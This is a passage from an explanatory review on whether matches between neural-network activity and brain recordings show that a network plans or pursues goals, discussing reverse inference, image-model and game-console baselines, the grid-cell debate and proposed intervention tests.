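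The resulting networks were modular, with many connections within groups of units and few between groups. They were also small-world networks, in which most connections are local but a signal can get from any unit to any other in a few steps. Brains have both properties. Units that carried similar information tended to be near one another, and the networks solved the task with less activity than comparison networks penalised for connection strength but not distance. A penalty on wiring can therefore produce several brain-like features together, without designers specifying each one.

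If the penalty strength, γ, is too small, the wiring hardly changes, and if it is too large, the network loses connections it needs. Researchers reported in 2025 that the best penalty depends on the network's size. One likely reason is that the penalty is a sum over connections. A network of 100 units has 9,900 possible connections between different units, and one of 800 units has 639,200. If the average penalty per connection stayed the same, the total would be about 65 times as large, so a value of γ that worked for the small network could make the penalty outweigh task performance when training the large one.

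These results concern structure and efficiency, and provide little evidence about goals. In the task that Achterberg and colleagues used, the network saw a target location, had to remember it after it disappeared, and then chose which of two moves led closer to the target. This required combining a remembered target with new options, which is one part of goal-directed choice. But there were only a few dozen combinations of target and options, few enough for the network to store an answer for each. The networks also learned from correct answers rather than reward, and the experimenters did not change what a target was worth after training. The study therefore does not show whether short wiring affects how readily a network pursues goals.

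The closest evidence on how resource penalties affect planning comes from the networks that Jensen and colleagues trained, which were penalised for strong connections and high activity but not for distance. In the task with random rewards, networks needed about 300 units and 90,000 connections to represent the whole future route. Smaller networks failed at the task instead of solving it another way. Networks trained on the simpler tasks had weaker connections, were less active and did not reliably represent future steps. This suggests that, under such penalties, training produces planning only if simpler methods are not good enough, though the comparison varied the task and not the penalties.

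## What a match with a brain region shows about goals

Parts of the prefrontal cortex help people to plan, and some networks predict activity in those parts. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. This brain region supports planning.
2. The network's activity predicts the region's activity.
3. Therefore, the network plans.

A match with a brain region involved in goals does not show that the network has goals, because the region also does other things and the network may match it on one of those. The match may even arise entirely because the person and the network are processing the same screen.

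### Reasoning backwards from a brain region

Reverse inference means concluding from activity in a brain region that a person is using a particular mental process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, pointed out that this is logically valid only if the region is active during that process and no other. Otherwise, the activity only changes the odds:

odds after = odds before × P(active | process) / P(active | no process)

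The fraction at the end is called the Bayes factor. Poldrack estimated it for Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19 percent) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5 percent). The Bayes factor is therefore about 2.3. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a task involved language should raise that to 69 percent after seeing activity there. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

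The result also depends on how large an area researchers examine. Poldrack's main analysis used a cube 20 millimetres wide. A 4-millimetre cube at the same place gave a factor of 4.5, and a 40-millimetre cube gave 1.7.

Some regions are even less selective. *When fixing problems kills personal development* reports that physical or mental effort activates the anterior cingulate cortex even without mental conflict, although many researchers had taken activity there as a sign of conflict. The same paper rejects the view that every reverse inference is invalid, which fits Poldrack's calculation that such inferences can provide weak evidence.

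Applying this reasoning to networks adds another problem. A person in a scanner has the brain region in question, but a network is linked to that region only by a regression from its activity to the region's signal, and the regression can pick up any part of the signal. Suppose that 9 percent of the variation in a voxel's signal comes from the player's plans, 1 percent from the position of an enemy on the screen, and the rest from noise, all independently. A network that represents only the enemy's position could then predict the signal with a correlation of 0.1, about as high as the best reasoning models reached in the gameplay scans, even though most of the variation that isn't noise comes from plans.

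### An image model that matches prefrontal areas

DINOv3, an image model from Meta, learns from unlabelled pictures, takes no actions and receives no reward. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) compares it with fMRI recordings of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. The paper also uses magnetoencephalography, a faster method that measures magnetic fields outside the head.

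DINOv3 predicted activity best in visual areas, but it also predicted activity in several prefrontal areas, including Brodmann areas 44 and 45, which make up Broca's area, a region involved in language. DINOv3 is unlikely to use language, since it has only ever processed pictures. A more likely explanation for the match is that activity in Broca's area depends partly on what a picture contains, perhaps because people silently name what they see.

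Raugel and colleagues trained eight versions of the model to find out what makes it resemble the brain:

- **Training:** The average correlation across voxels was 0.03 for the largest model before training and 0.09 afterwards. The match with early visual areas developed quickly, while the match with prefrontal areas needed far more training.
- **Size:** Among four smaller versions, the average rose from 0.096 with 21 million parameters to 0.107 with 1.1 billion. Larger models improved mainly in higher areas such as area 44.
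- **Kind of image:** Three copies with 300 million parameters each trained on 10 million everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. Training improved the match for all three, but the copy trained on everyday photographs did best in both early visual and prefrontal areas.

A network can therefore match prefrontal areas better because it is larger, has trained for longer or has seen more familiar images. If a reward-trained game player matches these areas better than another network does, researchers have to rule out all three explanations before crediting the difference to planning.

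The people in this study looked at pictures and judged whether they had seen them before, so their prefrontal activity probably had little to do with planning a route. An image model might be worse at predicting activity in the same areas while people plan. The study still shows that a network can match a prefrontal area without planning.

### A games console as a comparison

In *Brittle Brain Encoding*, Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a match with brain activity can be explained by information about the game alone. They tried to predict the brain activity of the five *Super Mario Bros.* players from a small reward-trained network, an untrained copy of that network, and the games console's working memory. The console's memory contains the current state of the game, such as the positions of Mario and his enemies, but has no policy or goal.

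To make the comparison fairer, Harel and colleagues compressed the console's memory to 3,872 numbers, matching the number of units they used from each network. They expected the trained network to predict brain activity best and the untrained network to come second, with the console's memory equal to it or slightly worse. They also expected all three to do much worse on game levels not used to fit the regressions, because none of them works much like a brain.

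Both predictions were right. For almost every player, the trained network came first, the untrained network second and the console's memory third, but the differences were small. All three produced similar brain maps, with R² peaking at about 0.3 in visual and attention areas. On two new levels, all three did far worse, and the drop was usually larger than any difference between them.

A record of the game is therefore enough to account for most of the trained network's score. Only the amount by which the network beats the console's memory could be due to what it learned, and even that may overstate the contribution of learning, because the memory stores the state of the game in a form that suits the console. A better arrangement of the same information might predict brain activity as well as the trained network did.

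The console's failure on new levels is also consistent with the regressions having overfitted the original levels. If two systems processed the game in the same way, the relationship between them should hold when the level changes.

### Similarity and goals can come apart

Real systems exist for every combination of similarity and goal pursuit. In this table, "well" and "poorly" are relative to other systems in the same study, because scores from different studies are not comparable.

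| | Predicts brain activity well | Predicts brain activity poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursues a goal** | Reasoning models that play unfamiliar games to win | EfficientZero and EMPA, which plan their moves in those games |
| **Pursues no goal** | DINOv3; a games console's memory | Untrained copies of the reasoning models |

EfficientZero and EMPA are known to plan, yet they matched players' brain activity much less well than the reasoning models did. The evidence that the reasoning models pursue goals comes from how they play, and nobody gave them a revaluation test in these games.

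A match is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for pursuing a goal. It could still be some evidence if goal-directed networks match the brain more often than other networks do. Nobody has measured either rate, but invented figures can illustrate why the rates matter.

Suppose 80 percent of goal-directed networks match a certain prefrontal area, and so do 70 percent of other networks. Out of 100 networks of each kind, 80 goal-directed networks and 70 others would match, so a match would raise the probability that a network is goal-directed from 50 percent to 80/150, or about 53 percent. If only one network in ten were goal-directed, a match would raise the probability from 10 to about 11 percent.

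Not finding a match would be slightly more informative in this example. It would lower the probability that a network is goal-directed from 50 to 40 percent, because 20 of the 50 networks without a match would be goal-directed.

Repeating the test would help only if the results were independent. Starting from even odds, it would take 17 independent matches of this strength to reach a probability of 90 percent. Matches with 17 brain areas in the same players would provide much less evidence, because all of those areas respond to the same game and one explanation, such as a good representation of the screen, could account for every match.

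### The dispute over grid cells

A match with single neurons might reveal more than a match with a blurred brain scan. The best-known test of this idea involves grid cells, neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex of rats and other mammals. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Grid cells help the animal keep track of its position from its own movements, a process called path integration.

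Several research groups reported that networks trained on path integration develop units that resemble grid cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues report in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that this happens in recurrent networks whose activity cannot be negative, and that these networks fit recorded neurons significantly better than hand-designed models do. If one task reliably produced one kind of activity, researchers might be able to infer the task from the activity, and could then hope to do the same for planning.

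In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how reliable the result was by training more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated animal's position in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. The networks received the starting position and the animal's velocity at each step. The researchers varied the design, the training algorithm and how the networks had to report the position, concentrating on settings similar to those that had produced grid cells before.

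Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like a grid cell, even though Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as a possible success if just one of its units scored high enough for a triangular pattern.

Whether grid cells appeared depended mostly on how the network had to report the position. Networks that reported coordinates did not develop them, and neither did networks that used artificial place cells that were each most active around one spot, with activity fading smoothly around it. Grid-like units appeared only when each place cell also had a ring of reduced activity around its spot, which real place cells lack, and only for particular versions of that ring. The spot width the researchers chose also set the spacing of the grid, and each network developed only one spacing, whereas a rodent has several. When Schaeffer and colleagues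 made the place cells more realistic by varying the number and width of their spots, the networks still tracked position well but did not develop grid cells.

They concluded that different objectives can lead to the same activity, and that one objective can lead to many kinds of activity. A match with the brain is therefore not enough to show what objective a network was trained on, and it shows even less about what the network itself pursues.

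### What defenders of the models reply

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that their theory predicted these results. The theory specifies which conditions should produce grid cells, and by their account grid cells appear robustly under those conditions and not under others. A phenomenon can depend on specific conditions without being fragile, just as ice forms reliably but only below a certain temperature.

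Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that the theory mainly explains the effect of the place cells researchers choose as targets, not the effect of path integration. With those targets, networks that receive no information about movement can also develop grid-like units. For one family of targets that the theory covers, networks developed grid cells only occasionally, even under the right conditions.

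In a later review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) take a middle position. They do not consider the need for particular settings fatal, since the brain could use those settings. They see the unrealistic place cells as a more serious problem. But they also find that path integration aligns the patterns of different units, as in the brain. Networks that only have to encode position may develop triangular patterns, but these are rotated relative to one another.

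Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells emerge robustly when a network must track its position, encode it accurately, and keep its activity low and non-negative. Schaeffer and colleagues have since obtained grids with several spacings, without using place cells as targets, by training networks to track position and keep the codes for different places well separated. The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest, since both now treat path integration as one of several requirements that together explain grid cells.

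This partial success does not easily extend to planning. Path integration is an exactly defined task, and researchers knew several detailed properties of grid cells that a model had to reproduce. Even so, the argument took about a decade, and no model trained or optimised for the task yet reproduces all four main properties that Dorrell and Whittington list.

### Similar cells with different jobs

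Even a close match between single cells does not show that they do the same job. Dorrell and Whittington describe an experiment in mice in which removing one type of receptor from the region disrupted grid cells but left other cells that respond to location intact. The mice became worse at path integration.

Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) ran a comparable experiment on a trained network with 4,096 recurrent units in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*. Removing the network's most grid-like units impaired path integration only about as much as removing random units. Removing 200 units from another group of 604, most of which responded in parallel bands across the floor, almost completely destroyed its ability to track position. Another network, described in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, performs path integration without any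 grid cells.

The network that Schøyen and colleagues studied therefore had grid cells, like the brain, but seems to have used a different method. Comparing activity alone would not have shown this.

Regression scores can hide such differences too. Networks of this kind had predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did, even though they develop few grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that some networks score higher because their activity is more varied, which gives the regression more ingredients to combine. They measured this variety as

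(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent pattern of activity. A network that varies equally along ten patterns has a value of 10. If one pattern accounts for 90 percent of the variation and nine others share the rest equally, the value is only about 1.2.

Networks with higher values predicted the mouse recordings better, and other groups found similar relationships for vision in macaques and hearing in people. Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that a correlation of this kind was not yet strong evidence. In 2023, they cited work by Han, Poggio and Cheung, who found that regression was poor at identifying the right network when it was among the candidates.

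### What would be stronger evidence

A better test would compare networks that differ only in whether they plan. Researchers could make two copies of a network that plans, then damage the connections used for planning in one copy, as in the interventions on the Sokoban network, and an equal number of other connections in the other. The copy that could not plan would play badly, but this would not affect the comparison, because it would only process frames from a person's game. If the planning connections improved the prediction of prefrontal activity and the others did not, shared input could not explain the difference. Training a second network to imitate the planner's moves would be a riskier control, because networks can learn to plan by imitation, as those of Jensen and colleagues did.

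The match should also depend on imagined futures. Experimenters could design pairs of levels with the same screen and the same best next move but different best routes afterwards, because the player was told beforehand of a different exit in each. The picture and the button press could not then explain a difference in the signal, but memory of the instruction could. The experimenters would therefore also need cases in which different instructions lead to the same route, and cases in which the same instruction leads to different routes because of walls the player has already seen. A signal that varies with the route in all these cases, in both the player and the network, would be hard to explain without some representation of the future.

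The strongest evidence would come from interventions that have the same effect in the network and the animal. Jensen and colleagues have already redirected a network's route with such an intervention, and the stimulation experiment they propose would show whether the same happens in an animal. The grid-cell experiments show why both need testing, since disrupting grid cells impaired the mice but removing similar units had no special effect on the network. Such experiments are more practical in mice than in people because researchers can control particular groups of neurons in mice.

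Tests like these could change the odds much more than an ordinary match. If 80 percent of networks that plan passed a test and only 10 percent of other networks did, passing would raise the probability that a network plans from 50 percent to 89 percent. A revaluation test would still be needed to find out which goal the network plans for.

### Brains as a source of ideas

Brain comparisons may be more useful for suggesting what to look for in a network than for proving that it is there. Poldrack similarly argues that reverse inference from brain scans can suggest a mental process nobody had considered, which researchers can then test in other ways.

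In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) make the most ambitious case for learning from such comparisons. They argue that the task and a few biological limits (for example, that activity uses energy and cannot be negative) greatly restrict which methods a network is likely to learn and how its individual units behave. The activity of single units may then reveal the method.

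One example is a network that has to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. A third input also indicates the answer, because it takes different values for yes and no. If the gap between those values is large, the network learns to use the third input and needs only two units. If the gap is small, it uses four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs. Both networks answer correctly, but it is easy to tell from their units which method each has learned.

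This works because the example has only two likely methods and researchers know what both look like inside a network. Nobody has a list of likely methods like this for a large network that plays a new game or writes computer code. Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that their thesis is far from proven and is hardest to apply in areas such as vision, where researchers often do not know the method or even the exact task.

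Research on the brain can still suggest mechanisms to test. For example, the theory of Jensen and colleagues proposes a separate group of neurons for each future step. Researchers can look for this arrangement in other artificial networks and test it by intervention. The result would be evidence about the network even if the theory of the prefrontal cortex that inspired the experiment proved wrong.
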